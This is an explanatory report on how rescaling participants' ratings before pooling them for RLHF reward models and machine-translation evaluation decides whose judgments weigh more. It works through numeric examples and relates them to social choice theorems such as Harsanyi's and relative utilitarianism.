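# How normalizing people's ratings of AI behavior decides whose judgments weigh more

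## From participants' ratings to training data, and the problem of comparing people

Developers who train chatbots often ask people, called participants in this report, to score a chatbot's answers, and then combine the scores into one verdict per answer. Some participants spread their scores across the whole scale, while others keep them near the middle. Some projects therefore rescale each participant's ratings before combining them, a step called normalization. Rescaling changes how much each participant can influence the group's verdict, so this routine data cleaning raises an old problem in economics and philosophy, which is how to add one person's preferences to another's.

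### The route from a rating to a trained model

Suppose a participant, Ines, asks a chatbot a question and gets three answers, A, B and C. She uses sliders to score them 80, 60 and 20 out of 100. PRISM, the public dataset that Raj (2026) reanalyzed in *PEBS*, contains such scores from about 1,500 participants.

The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe stage by stage. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its last layer and puts in a part that outputs a single number. This is the reward model, and its job is to score answers roughly as people would. Its training data are mostly comparisons. Ines's three ratings yield three of them: A over B, A over C, B over C. The developer then fits the scores so that the probability of someone preferring A to B equals

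1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It contains only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stage can magnify small differences in the reward. In the idealized solution, a reward gap g between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(βg), where β sets how hard the training pushes. With β at 10, a pooling rule that triples a gap from 0.1 to 0.3 raises that multiplier from about 2.7 to about 20.

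Rescaling has no effect if the developer turns each participant's ratings into comparisons before pooling them, because no ordinary rescaling changes how Ines's answers rank. Every comparison then counts once, however large the gap between the ratings, and participants who supply more comparisons have more influence. Rescaling matters a great deal if the developer pools the numbers themselves, as in *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging edited images. Several annotators scored written critiques from 1 to 5. The team converted each annotator's scores into percentiles of that annotator's own scores, averaged the percentiles across annotators, and used the result, after one more mapping, as the target for a reward model. The team also dropped one annotator for severe bias, in effect giving that person a weight of zero.

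Ratings can also decide which written principles guide an AI system's training. A consultation may ask members of the public to score candidate principles and put the winning ones into a document called a "constitution". Halpern and colleagues note that such a constitution is itself a product of aggregated preferences, so writing one also raises the question of how to combine people's ratings.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whom to recruit, what to ask them, and how to aggregate their answers among the decisions that every RLHF pipeline requires. It finds that developers' technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

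### Four ways to pool the same numbers

A second participant, Tom, scores the same three answers 55, 50 and 40. He agrees with Ines about their order and relative spacing, since both place B two thirds of the way up from C to A. But his scores span only 15 points, while hers span 60.

The developer can leave both sets of ratings unchanged or apply one of three common transforms. In the formulas below, s is a participant's rating, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated from that participant's ratings only.

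| Choice | What a rating s becomes | Ines (A, B, C) | Tom (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | s | 80, 60, 20 | 55, 50, 40 |
| Min-max rescaling | (s − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0 |
| Standardization | (s − mean) / SD | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| Rank transform | (number of answers rated lower) / (number of answers − 1) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

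(For ties, the rank transform usually counts each tied answer as half an answer rated lower.)

When everyone has rated the same answers, the subtractions in the table have no effect on the outcome. They shift all of a participant's scores by the same amount, and the shift cancels as soon as the developer compares two group totals. The division is what matters. Write d for whatever the developer divides a participant's ratings by. The gap between the totals for A and B is then the sum, over all participants, of

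(rating of A − rating of B) / d.

So 1/d is that participant's weight. Raw averaging sets d to 1 for everybody, min-max rescaling sets it to the participant's range, and standardization sets it to the participant's standard deviation. The rank transform does not fit this pattern because it also changes the spacing between ratings, moving B from two thirds of the way up to halfway.

A participant's influence here means how far their ratings can move the differences between the group's totals. Under raw averaging, Ines moves the gap between A and C by 60 points and Tom moves it by 15, so she has four times his influence. Under any of the three transforms, they have equal influence. Raw averaging is therefore a fourth option, no more neutral than the other three. It can be defended on the grounds that the ends of the scale limit everyone equally and each participant decides how much of the scale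 to use, but this assumes Tom knew he was giving up influence by staying near the middle.

A participant who rates every answer 50 has a range and a standard deviation of zero, so the developer has to make up a rule to avoid dividing by zero. After min-max rescaling, a participant who gives 51, 50 and 50 has as much influence as Ines on the comparison between A and C, even though that participant's ratings differ by only one point. When participants rate different answers, as they will if each one writes their own question, the subtractions no longer cancel. A generous scorer then raises the scores of whichever answers she happened to see, so correcting for her generosity changes how the answers compare.

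### A unit that preferences leave open

People's preferences alone don't determine how to convert their ratings into a common unit of how much each person cares. If they did, the developer could find the right divisor for comparing Ines's 60 points with Tom's 15.

The standard theory of utility shows why. Suppose Ines can choose between answer B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is two thirds, then B is two thirds of the way from C to A on her utility scale. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, build their measure of strength of preference from lotteries of this kind. Enough of them would determine the order of all Ines's options and the relative size of every gap between them, but not how large the distance from C to A is for Ines compared with the same distance for Tom. Multiplying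 all of Tom's utilities by four, or adding seven to them, would not change the choices they describe.

(Nobody offers participants lotteries in practice, of course. A developer who reads Ines's 60 as "two thirds of the way up" is already assuming that her ratings behave like utilities.)

The economist John Harsanyi made this gap easy to see by proving how much can be derived without filling it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the argument its first form, and Karni and Weymark state a modern version with three main conditions:

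- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory: they rank all lotteries consistently, they have no sudden jumps, and mixing the same third lottery into two others does not reverse the ranking of those two.
- Society's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if at least one person also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it.

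These premises imply that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference. The weights are all positive if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries that only this person cares about. The mild-looking premises therefore exclude, for instance, a rule that multiplies people's utilities together, or one that counts only the utility of the worst-off.

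But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, explains that an unweighted sum can represent society's ranking if the individual utility scales are chosen to suit, but will generally get the ranking wrong on other scales. If we multiply Tom's utilities by four and divide his weight by four, the weighted sum still gives the same ranking. The size of his weight therefore means nothing until someone fixes his unit, and choosing weights and choosing units are the same task. When a developer divides each participant's ratings by their range or standard deviation, she is making the choice that the theorem leaves open.

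In a note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi conceded that his postulates leave room for value judgments about the relative weights, and that extra postulates could settle the weights only as far as comparisons between people have an objective basis. He thought they had some. He argued that if two people have no observable differences, there are no grounds to suppose that they differ in their capacity for satisfaction. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer much with Ines and Tom, who do differ observably, since one of them used four times as much of the slider as the other. The developer needs to know whether that is evidence about how much they care or only about how they handle sliders.

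Kenneth Arrow was more pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his 1951 view that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". If Arrow was right, no study of rating behavior could show that one divisor is correct, and choosing a transform is purely a decision. Karni and Weymark take a middle position. They use relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 before adding, and they say that this rests on a normative judgment. The rule treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

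Philosophers also disagree about whether utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being at all, since someone's choices among gambles may reflect dislike of risk as well as how good the outcomes are. Amartya Sen and Weymark raised this objection to Harsanyi's work. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, and that the dispute is therefore mostly about words. The dispute is about the spacing within one person's scale, so settling it either way would still leave no way to convert one person's scale into another's.

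The problem of comparing people is easy to overlook in machine learning because a model can fix the unit of utility by assumption. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take the population's average utility as the proper target of training and cite Harsanyi in support. They assume that everyone's choices carry random noise of the same size, which serves as the common unit. Someone who nearly always picks A over B is therefore treated as having a larger utility gap between the two than someone who wavers. This convention is workable, but the comparison between people comes from the assumption of equal noise, and the choices would fit other assumptions just as well.

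### Repairing a measurement or redistributing influence

There are, then, two ways to read what happens when a developer divides Tom's ratings by 15 and Ines's by 60.

On the measurement reading, Tom and Ines hold the same opinion, but Tom tends to avoid the ends of the scale. Raw averaging gave Ines four times his influence only because she uses the slider differently, and normalization corrects this. Raj treats PRISM this way. He models a participant's score as a personal slope times the reward model's score, plus a personal offset. He fits both numbers for 1,394 participants, pulling each fit toward the population average when the participant has little data. Compared with using one slope and one offset for everyone, this cut the error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.6%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points on the 100-point scale.

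Participants differ in stable ways in how they use the numbers, but this supports the measurement reading less than it might seem to. The offsets, which cancel when everyone rates the same answers, accounted for more of the gain than the slopes, which do affect influence. A shallow slope is also ambiguous because it could come from a habit of compressing the scale, from weak opinions, or from tastes that the reward model does not capture.

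On the influence reading, Tom's ratings are close together because he does not much mind which answer wins. Dividing by his range then makes his mild preference count as much as Ines's strong one. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers may miss this because standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth. That is a fair approximation when a question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, and rescaling then mostly gives a cleaner estimate. But when people disagree about what a good answer is, there is no single truth to estimate, and fitting the reward model means choosing between their views.

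The arithmetic is the same on both readings. Dividing by the range quadruples Tom's influence relative to Ines's, whatever the reason for his narrow range. The disagreement is over whether his influence was right beforehand. (Someone who thinks that each person should have an equal say, however strongly they feel, will want the division even if Tom really is indifferent. That is a principle about fairness, and no finding about rating habits would establish it or refute it.)

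Both readings can be true at once. Suppose Tom cares half as much as Ines, and his habit of staying near the middle halves his numbers again, so her 60 points correspond to his 15. Weighting by how much each person cares would give him half her influence. Raw averaging gives him a quarter and min-max rescaling gives him the same as her, so each is wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions. Rescaling removes the effect of his habit, but also the real difference in how much they care. Tom's three numbers would look the same whether his habit explained all of the gap between him and Ines or none of it, so the developer needs other evidence about him, such as how widely he spreads his scores on a question where his views are plainly strong.

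## A worked example: four ways of adding up the same ratings

Ines and Tom put the three answers in the same order, so no choice of weights could have changed their joint verdict. Weights start to matter once participants disagree. Suppose that Ana, Carl and Ben each rate the same four answers from 0 to 100:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 85 | 2 | 0 |
| Carl | 40 | 49 | 50 | 60 |
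| Ben | 50 | 52 | 58 | 54 |

Ana likes A and B and thinks C and D are worthless. Carl ranks the answers in the opposite order but uses only 20 points of the scale. Ben prefers C, and his ratings span 8 points.

### Four methods, four winners

The developer pools these ratings by the same four methods as before, adding up the columns. Totals and averages put the answers in the same order as long as everyone rates everything. Carl's 49 for answer B, for example, becomes (49 − 40)/20 = 0.45 under min-max rescaling and (49 − 49.75)/7.08 = −0.11 under standardization. For the rank transform, she gives each participant's favorite 3 points, the next 2, then 1, then 0. These points are three times what the formula in the earlier table gives, but the order of the answers doesn't change because everyone's points are multiplied by the same factor.

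| Method | Participant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | **Total** | **190** | 186 | 110 | 114 |
| Min-max rescaling | Ana | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Carl | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Ben | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| | **Total** | 1.00 | **1.55** | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Standardization | Ana | 1.16 | 0.83 | −0.97 | −1.01 |
| | Carl | −1.38 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.45 |
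| | Ben | −1.18 | −0.51 | 1.52 | 0.17 |
| | **Total** | −1.40 | 0.22 | 0.59 | **0.60** |
| Rank transform | Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Carl | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Ben | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| | **Total** | 3 | 4 | **6** | 5 |

Each answer wins once. Answer A, the winner under raw averaging, comes last under all three transforms. (The standard deviations here use division by four, the number of ratings. Some software divides by three, which shrinks every standardized score by the same 13% and leaves the order alone.)

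The ratings in this example were chosen so that the winner depends on the method, and some of the margins are small. If Ben had given B 51 instead of 52, C would have won under min-max rescaling. If Carl had given D 59 instead of 60, C would have won under standardization too. The example is therefore not evidence that the choice of transform usually changes the winner. When most participants agree, or when one answer is far ahead, the same answer will often win under all four methods.

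Real rankings do change, though, when ratings are standardized. Machine translation researchers ask people to score translations on numerical scales, and sometimes publish both raw and standardized averages. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports both, and the two averages rank the translation systems differently, most noticeably in the paper's "multimodal" experiment. People who build country rankings have the same problem, but they combine indicators such as school enrollment instead of participants' ratings, and rank countries instead of answers. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) suggests that they test a ranking by recalculating it with min-max rescaling, with standardization and with ranks. A developer could do the same with participants' ratings in a few minutes, and would at least learn whether the choice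 of transform matters for her data.

### Why the winner changes

The multipliers are 1/range for min-max rescaling and 1/SD for standardization, and it helps to express them relative to Ana's:

| | Range | SD | Weight of one point, min-max (Ana = 1) | Weight of one point, standardization (Ana = 1) | Range / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 46.06 | 1 | 1 | 2.17 |
| Carl | 20 | 7.08 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.82 |
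| Ben | 8 | 2.96 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 2.70 |

Ana prefers A to B by 15 points, Carl prefers B by 9 and Ben prefers B by 2, so A leads by 4 points in the raw totals. Min-max rescaling makes one of Carl's points count as much as five of Ana's, and one of Ben's as much as twelve and a half. Ana's 15 points become 0.15 for A, while Carl's 9 become 0.45 for B and Ben's 2 become 0.25 for B, so B leads by 0.55.

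Standardization and min-max rescaling both boost small spreads, but they give different winners here because switching from min-max rescaling to standardization multiplies each participant's influence by range/SD, which varies between participants (last column). Everyone's influence number rises, but Ana's rises by a factor of 2.17 and Carl's by a factor of 2.82, so Ana loses about 23% of her influence relative to Carl and about 20% relative to Ben.

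That is enough to make B lose to C. Under min-max rescaling, Ana favors B over C by 0.83, while Carl and Ben favor C by 0.05 and 0.75, so B wins by 0.03. Under standardization, Ana's 0.83 becomes 1.80, but Carl and Ben's total rises from 0.80 to 2.17, so C wins by 0.37. C and D are even closer. Under min-max rescaling, Carl's preference for D and Ben's preference for C are both 0.5 and cancel exactly, so Ana's two-point preference for C puts C ahead. Under standardization, Carl's multiplier rises slightly more than Ben's, and D wins by less than 0.02.

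Ana loses influence in the switch because her ratings sit in two bunches, one at each end of her range, which makes her standard deviation large for that range. Carl has one rating at each end and two near the middle, so his standard deviation is small for his range. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which compares such rules mainly as ways to weigh moral theories against each other, calls these two patterns "Bipolar" and "Outlier". A Bipolar theory sorts nearly all acts into permissible and impermissible, with little difference within each group. An Outlier theory finds most options about equally good but a few of them wonderful or terrible. Switching from min-max rescaling to standardization shifts influence from Bipolar theories to Outlier theories, and likewise between people who rate in these patterns.

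With four answers, the switch can raise one participant's influence relative to another's by at most 41%. Range/SD is lowest, at exactly 2, when two ratings sit at each end, and highest, at √8 or about 2.83, when one sits at each end and the other two are exactly midway. Ana is near the lower limit and Carl is almost at the upper one, so the example is close to the worst case for four answers. The upper limit grows with the number of answers n, as √(2n). If participants rate 100 answers each, it is about 14. The switch then raises the influence of a participant with one rating at each end and 98 exactly midway about sevenfold, relative to a participant who splits the answers evenly between the two ends.

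*How to Standardize (If You Must)* (D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could avoid the choice between the range and the standard deviation. The paper considers rescaling rules that satisfy a few mild conditions, mainly that larger gaps between someone's raw values remain larger after rescaling. Suppose such a rule summarizes a set of values by two or more separate statistics, each of which behaves like an average or a measure of spread. The paper proves that the rule must then use exactly two of them, and that it must subtract one quantity and divide by another. Min-max rescaling and standardization both have this form, as do versions that use the median. A rule that used the mean, the standard deviation and the minimum together would break one of the conditions. The developer must still choose which measure of spread to divide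 by, and the theorem does not show which is better.

Rank transforms fail their main condition because they don't rescale all of a person's gaps by the same factor. Ana's 83-point gap between B and C becomes one step, and so does her 2-point gap between C and D. Each of her points is therefore worth 1/83 of a step in the first gap and half a step in the second, so no single multiplier describes the change in her influence. Her small gaps grow relative to her large ones. C wins under the rank transform mainly because the transform removes the best evidence against C, which is how much worse than B Ana rated it.

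D'Agostino and colleagues give an example of how odd the results of ranking can look. One set of 100 values contains ten 6s, a single 5 and eighty-nine 2s. Another contains nine 6s, a single 3 and ninety 2s. The 3 ranks tenth in its set and the 5 ranks eleventh, so the 3 has the better rank, even though it is only one point above the 2s and the 5 is only one point below the 6s. Standardization gives the 5 a score of 2.09 and the 3 a score of 0.55.

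In return, ranking makes the raters' numbers uniform. A table in the Joint Research Centre's *Step 4*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's research service, shows that min-max rescaling equalizes only ranges, standardization equalizes only variances, and ranking equalizes both. With ranks, Ana, Carl and Ben all contribute the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and differ only in how they assign them.

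### An extra answer changes the weights

Now suppose the developer adds a fifth answer, E, which Ana and Carl both rate 50 and Ben rates 0. The ratings of the first four answers stay the same.

| Method | | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | before | 190 | 186 | 110 | 114 | |
| | after | 190 | 186 | 110 | 114 | 100 |
| Min-max rescaling | before | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.50 | |
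| | after | 1.86 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Standardization | before | −1.40 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.60 | |
| | after | 0.06 | 1.21 | −0.36 | 0.98 | −1.89 |
| Rank transform | before | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | |
| | after | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Ben's ratings now run from 0 to 58 instead of 50 to 58, so his min-max multiplier falls from 1/8 to 1/58. After normalization, he used to give C one point more than A, and now he gives it only 0.14 more. Because C depended on Ben's support, it drops from second place to last among the original four.

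Under standardization, adding E changes the winner from D to B. Ben's standard deviation rises from 2.96 to 21.56, which cuts his influence over the first four answers to about a seventh of what it was. E comes last by a wide margin. A developer who included a weak answer for variety would have changed which of the good answers won, because one participant hated the weak one.

Under raw averaging, an extra answer cannot change the order of the others, because each answer's total depends only on its own ratings. The rank transform keeps the original four in order here, but C's lead over D shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and a different extra answer could reverse it. Social choice theorists call the property that fails here independence of irrelevant alternatives. The LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization has this property if the rule also respects unanimous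 preferences and has no dictator.

Removing answers has similar effects. If the participants had rated only B and C, then under each of the three transforms the gap between the better and worse answer would have been the same for every participant. C would have beaten B by two participants to one. When all four answers are rated, min-max rescaling puts B ahead.

The developer also has to decide which ratings to use when she calculates someone's range or standard deviation. If participants rate answers to many questions, she can rescale each question separately or all of them together. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls these approaches narrow and broad. With the narrow approach, Ben's 8-point spread on this question counts as a full 1, even if he used the whole scale on every other question and plainly cared less about this one. With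 the broad approach, his range might be 100, so the same spread would count as 0.08.

The paper favors the broad approach, partly because it allows more to be at stake in some decisions than in others. It also shows that every narrow method of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options come up in pairs. But the broad approach is hard to apply, because one needs to know how an option compares with all the others that might ever come up. For ratings, the nearest equivalent is to use everything a participant has rated. *ELQA* (2022), a project on questions about English usage, took this approach. Its raters scored five candidate answers to each question from 1 to 5, and the team standardized each rater's scores on a given criterion over all the questions that rater had seen. The team points out that this ignores which answers belonged to the same question, so it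 does not directly measure how a rater ranked the five candidates.

### Amplified noise

A fourth participant, Mia, joins the original example. She thinks all four answers are equally good and means to give each of them 50, but her hand slips and she gives one of them 51.

In the raw totals this changes nothing, since A leads by 4 points. Under min-max rescaling, the answer that got 51 receives a full point from Mia and the other three receive nothing. The existing totals lie between 1.00 and 1.55, so an extra point puts any of the four answers in first place. Under standardization, too, whichever answer Mia's hand slipped on wins. The rank transform is a little more resistant. It gives the other three answers 1 point each for their tie, so the answer that got 51 gains 2 points on them. That is enough to put D first if D got the 51, but B would only tie with C, and A would still be behind.

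If Mia's hand had not slipped, her ratings would all have been equal, and the developer would have needed a special rule for a range of zero. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* leaves such ratings as they are, so they have no influence. That is sensible for a participant who is perfectly indifferent, but it means a participant's influence jumps from zero to full as soon as one rating moves by one point.

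The problem also affects participants who do have preferences, though less severely. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* notes that someone's score can be wrong because they hurried, misread something, or paid attention to a different aspect of quality each time. Suppose such errors typically move a rating by 3 points. Min-max rescaling turns that into an error of 0.03 in Ana's scores and 0.375 in Ben's. Ben's error is larger than the distance between his scores for B and D, and more than ten times the margin by which B beat C.

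In a large group, many of these errors cancel. If 1,000 participants were all like Mia, with slips landing at random, they would typically move the gap between two answers by about 22 points under min-max rescaling. Another 1,000 participants who preferred one answer to the other by an average of 0.1 would move it by 100 points. Random slips therefore matter mainly in small groups and close contests. Slips that everyone shares are worse because they don't cancel. For example, people might tend to leave the slider slightly higher on whichever answer they see first.

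The developer can limit the damage by setting a minimum divisor. If she never divides by less than 20, Mia's slip is worth 0.05 and Ben's ratings run from 0 to 0.4. B then wins with 1.40 against 1.20 for D, and Mia's slip can't change that. However, this method treats a range below 20 points as a sign of weak preference. If Ben is a cautious rater with strong views, it gives him less influence than he should have.

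### When participants rate different answers

Subtracting each participant's mean has been harmless so far because everyone rated the same answers, but it matters when some ratings are missing. Suppose Ana sees only answers A and B, which she rates 100 and 85 as before, while Carl and Ben rate all four. The developer now has to use averages, because A and B have three ratings each and C and D have two:

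| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 63.3 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Average after subtracting each participant's mean | −1.9 | −3.3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

A drops from first place to third, and D moves into first. Ana's mean is now 92.5, so her 85 for B counts as 7.5 points below her average, even though she thinks highly of B.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how Ana would have rated the answers she never saw. She would have given C a 2 and D a 0, so here it is a bad mistake. But if she were generous and gave everything about 90, the raw averages would be misleading, because A and B would lead only because Ana happened to rate them. The developer sees a 100 and an 85 in either case. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) makes the same point about annotators who score separate sets of sentences. An annotator with a higher mean may be more lenient or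 may have had better translations to score, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Knowles then measured how much this matters in practice, using data from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Annotators scored translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers standardized the scores before ranking the systems. Under an older design, annotators scored separate sentences, and almost every batch of 100 included every system. Under a newer design, they scored whole documents, so a batch often had room for only some of the systems. Knowles removed the lowest-ranked system, recalculated the standardized scores and rankings, and checked whether the remaining systems stayed in the same order. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings under the newer design and 4 of 21 under the older one. When she removed the highest-ranked system instead, it changed in 17 of 25 and 0 of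 21.

A system's raw average doesn't depend on which other systems are in the data, so these changes must come from the standardization. They also mostly disappear when annotators see a similar mix of systems, which suggests that the subtraction distorted the rankings more than the division did. Many of the changes were small, such as two neighboring systems trading places, but some were larger. In the 2020 English–German ranking, Knowles left the machine systems' scores unchanged and lowered only those of the human translations that annotators had rated alongside them. The system AFRL ranked significantly above PROMT_NMT when she divided the human translations' scores by 1.5, but significantly below it when she divided them by 2.

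Leaving the ratings raw also causes a problem, because a system scores worse if it happens to get the harsh annotators. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this with professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Harsh raters mark more errors, or more serious ones, so their larger numbers dominate the averages, which the team considers undesirable "if we trust all raters equally". Three raters had marked every translation, so the team could simulate thousands of smaller studies by sampling from the ratings. They measured how often a repeat of a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference in the original.

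The biggest improvement came from having the same rater score every system's version of a given text. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations to raters at random. Standardization helped a good deal with random assignment but much less when the same rater scored every version, so Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly. They also warn that a more repeatable ranking could be further from the true one. This is a real concern with standardization, which would produce the same errors every time if it reduced the influence of the participants with the strongest reasons for their ratings.

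When participants can't all rate everything, Knowles suggests giving them one common set to rate first. The developer then uses each person's mean and standard deviation on that set to rescale their other ratings. If the four answers were the common set, Ana's mean would be 46.75, and an 85 from her would count as strong praise. Knowles cautions that people may use the scale differently on the common set than on later batches. Each person's influence also depends heavily on which answers are in the set. Adding answer E, for example, would cut Ben's influence to about a seventh.

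## Axioms for min-max rescaling: relative utilitarianism

Economists have looked for general principles that could show which divisor is right, which trying out transforms on examples can't do. Several have proved theorems in favor of relative utilitarianism, the rule that applies min-max rescaling to people's utilities and then adds them. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace the idea to at least 1951, when Arrow attributed it to Abraham Kaplan. They remark that economists have criticized it almost as often as they have used it.

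### The theorem of Dhillon and Mertens

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of them is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's conditions and applies them to a setting where each person ranks every lottery over a fixed set of options. These rankings obey the axioms of expected utility theory, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and so does society's.

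Harsanyi considered one set of people with given preferences. Dhillon and Mertens want a rule that covers every possible combination of preferences, so they have to say how the weights may change when people's preferences change. Harsanyi's conditions allow the weights to change in almost any way. For example, Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, mention a planner who nearly ignores people with "bad taste" and another who gives extra weight to people with unusual preferences to protect minorities.

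The main axioms of the 1999 theorem, in plain words, are these:

- **Anonymity:** if people trade preferences with each other, society's ranking stays the same.
- **Monotonicity:** roughly, one more person's support for an option must not count against it.
- **Continuity:** slight changes in people's preferences must not cause certain kinds of jump in society's ranking.
- **Independence of redundant alternatives:** an option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. Changing which lottery it matches must not change how society ranks the others.

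For instance, if everyone thinks answer F is as good as a coin toss between A and B, F is redundant. If everyone came to see F as just as good as A instead, society's ranking of A, B and the rest must not change.

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up people's rescaled utilities, is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2013) describes the rule as leaving out people who are indifferent between all the options, so a participant who rates every answer 50 would not be counted.

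The continuity axiom is the hardest to interpret, because the obvious version would rule out relative utilitarianism. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person's rescaled utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. The middle option wins for any positive ε, but when ε is zero, society is indifferent between all three. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a more intricate version. Without it, their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many people share their preferences, so a rule could give less weight to each member of a large bloc.

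### Why other options have to count

Dhillon and Mertens describe the main change to Arrow's conditions as allowing society's ranking to depend on how strong people's preferences are. Arrow's independence condition prevents this. In the worked example, Ana prefers B to C and Ben prefers C to B. If the developer may use only those two facts, she has no reason to call either preference stronger.

To find a difference, she has to look at other answers. Suppose for now that the ratings behave like lottery utilities. Then Ana values getting B instead of C as much as an 83-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting her best answer instead of her worst. Ben values getting C instead of B as much as a 75-point increase in the chance of getting his best answer instead of his worst. Both figures depend on answers other than B and C. Dhillon and Mertens argue at the start of their abstract that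 we can only find evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's by looking at how each of them compares the two options with others.

Arrow's condition prevents a social ranking from depending on how strongly people favor a compromise option. Suppose two people have opposite first and last choices, and both place a third option at α on a scale from 0 to 1. This compromise gives both of them nearly everything they want if α is 0.9 and almost nothing if α is 0.1. Neither person's order differs between the two cases, so Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking in both. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives a two-person example of this kind. Relative utilitarianism gives the compromise a total of 2α and each of the other options a total of 1, so the compromise wins when α is above one half.

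Keeping Arrow's condition would not have led to a different rule either. Börgers and Choo point out that Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when everyone's preferences obey expected utility theory. The condition therefore has to be weakened, though not necessarily in this way. Under the weaker version, an option can matter if it extends someone's range, but it is irrelevant if everyone agrees that it is equivalent to a mixture of the others.

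### Where equality between people comes in

A rule can satisfy the axiom about redundant options and still weigh people unequally. For example, a developer could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then count Ana's twice. Her rule would respect unanimous preferences and satisfy the redundancy axiom, but it would violate anonymity. Every proof of relative utilitarianism needs a premise that excludes such a rule, and different proofs use different premises.

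In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, the working paper behind a 1998 article, Dhillon (1995) replaces continuity, which she says has no clear ethical meaning, with an "extended Pareto" axiom. The axiom applies when society is divided into two groups and there is some way of combining preferences within each group. If both groups find one lottery at least as good as another, society must too. Dhillon argues that each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences, and that her version of the redundancy condition makes the weight equal to 1/range. She observes that her axioms assume no comparisons between people but lead to full comparability. If any one axiom is responsible, she says, it must be anonymity, because it forbids different scales for different people.

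Her proof may not hold, however. In *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, Börgers and Choo (2017) refute a result that the 1998 article relies on. Karni and Weymark consider it an open question whether the article's axiomatization is correct. The 1999 theorem does not use the extended Pareto axiom.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo start from a planner's choices. Suppose a planner is indifferent between two lotteries that differ only for Ana and Ben. Switching from one to the other raises Ana's chance of getting her best answer instead of her worst by 10 points, and lowers Ben's by 20. The planner is trading two points of Ben's for one of Ana's, which reveals that Ana has twice Ben's weight. Börgers and Choo then make three assumptions about these rates of exchange:

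- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- It doesn't change when one of them changes their mind about a redundant option.
- It treats people symmetrically.

Without symmetry, each person would have a fixed weight, but one person's weight could be larger than another's. Symmetry makes every rate equal to 1. Börgers and Choo say that their approach is descriptive and that it doesn't matter for their purposes whether the axioms are morally plausible. A developer who uses min-max rescaling can therefore learn from their theorem which trade-offs she is making, but not whether she should make them.

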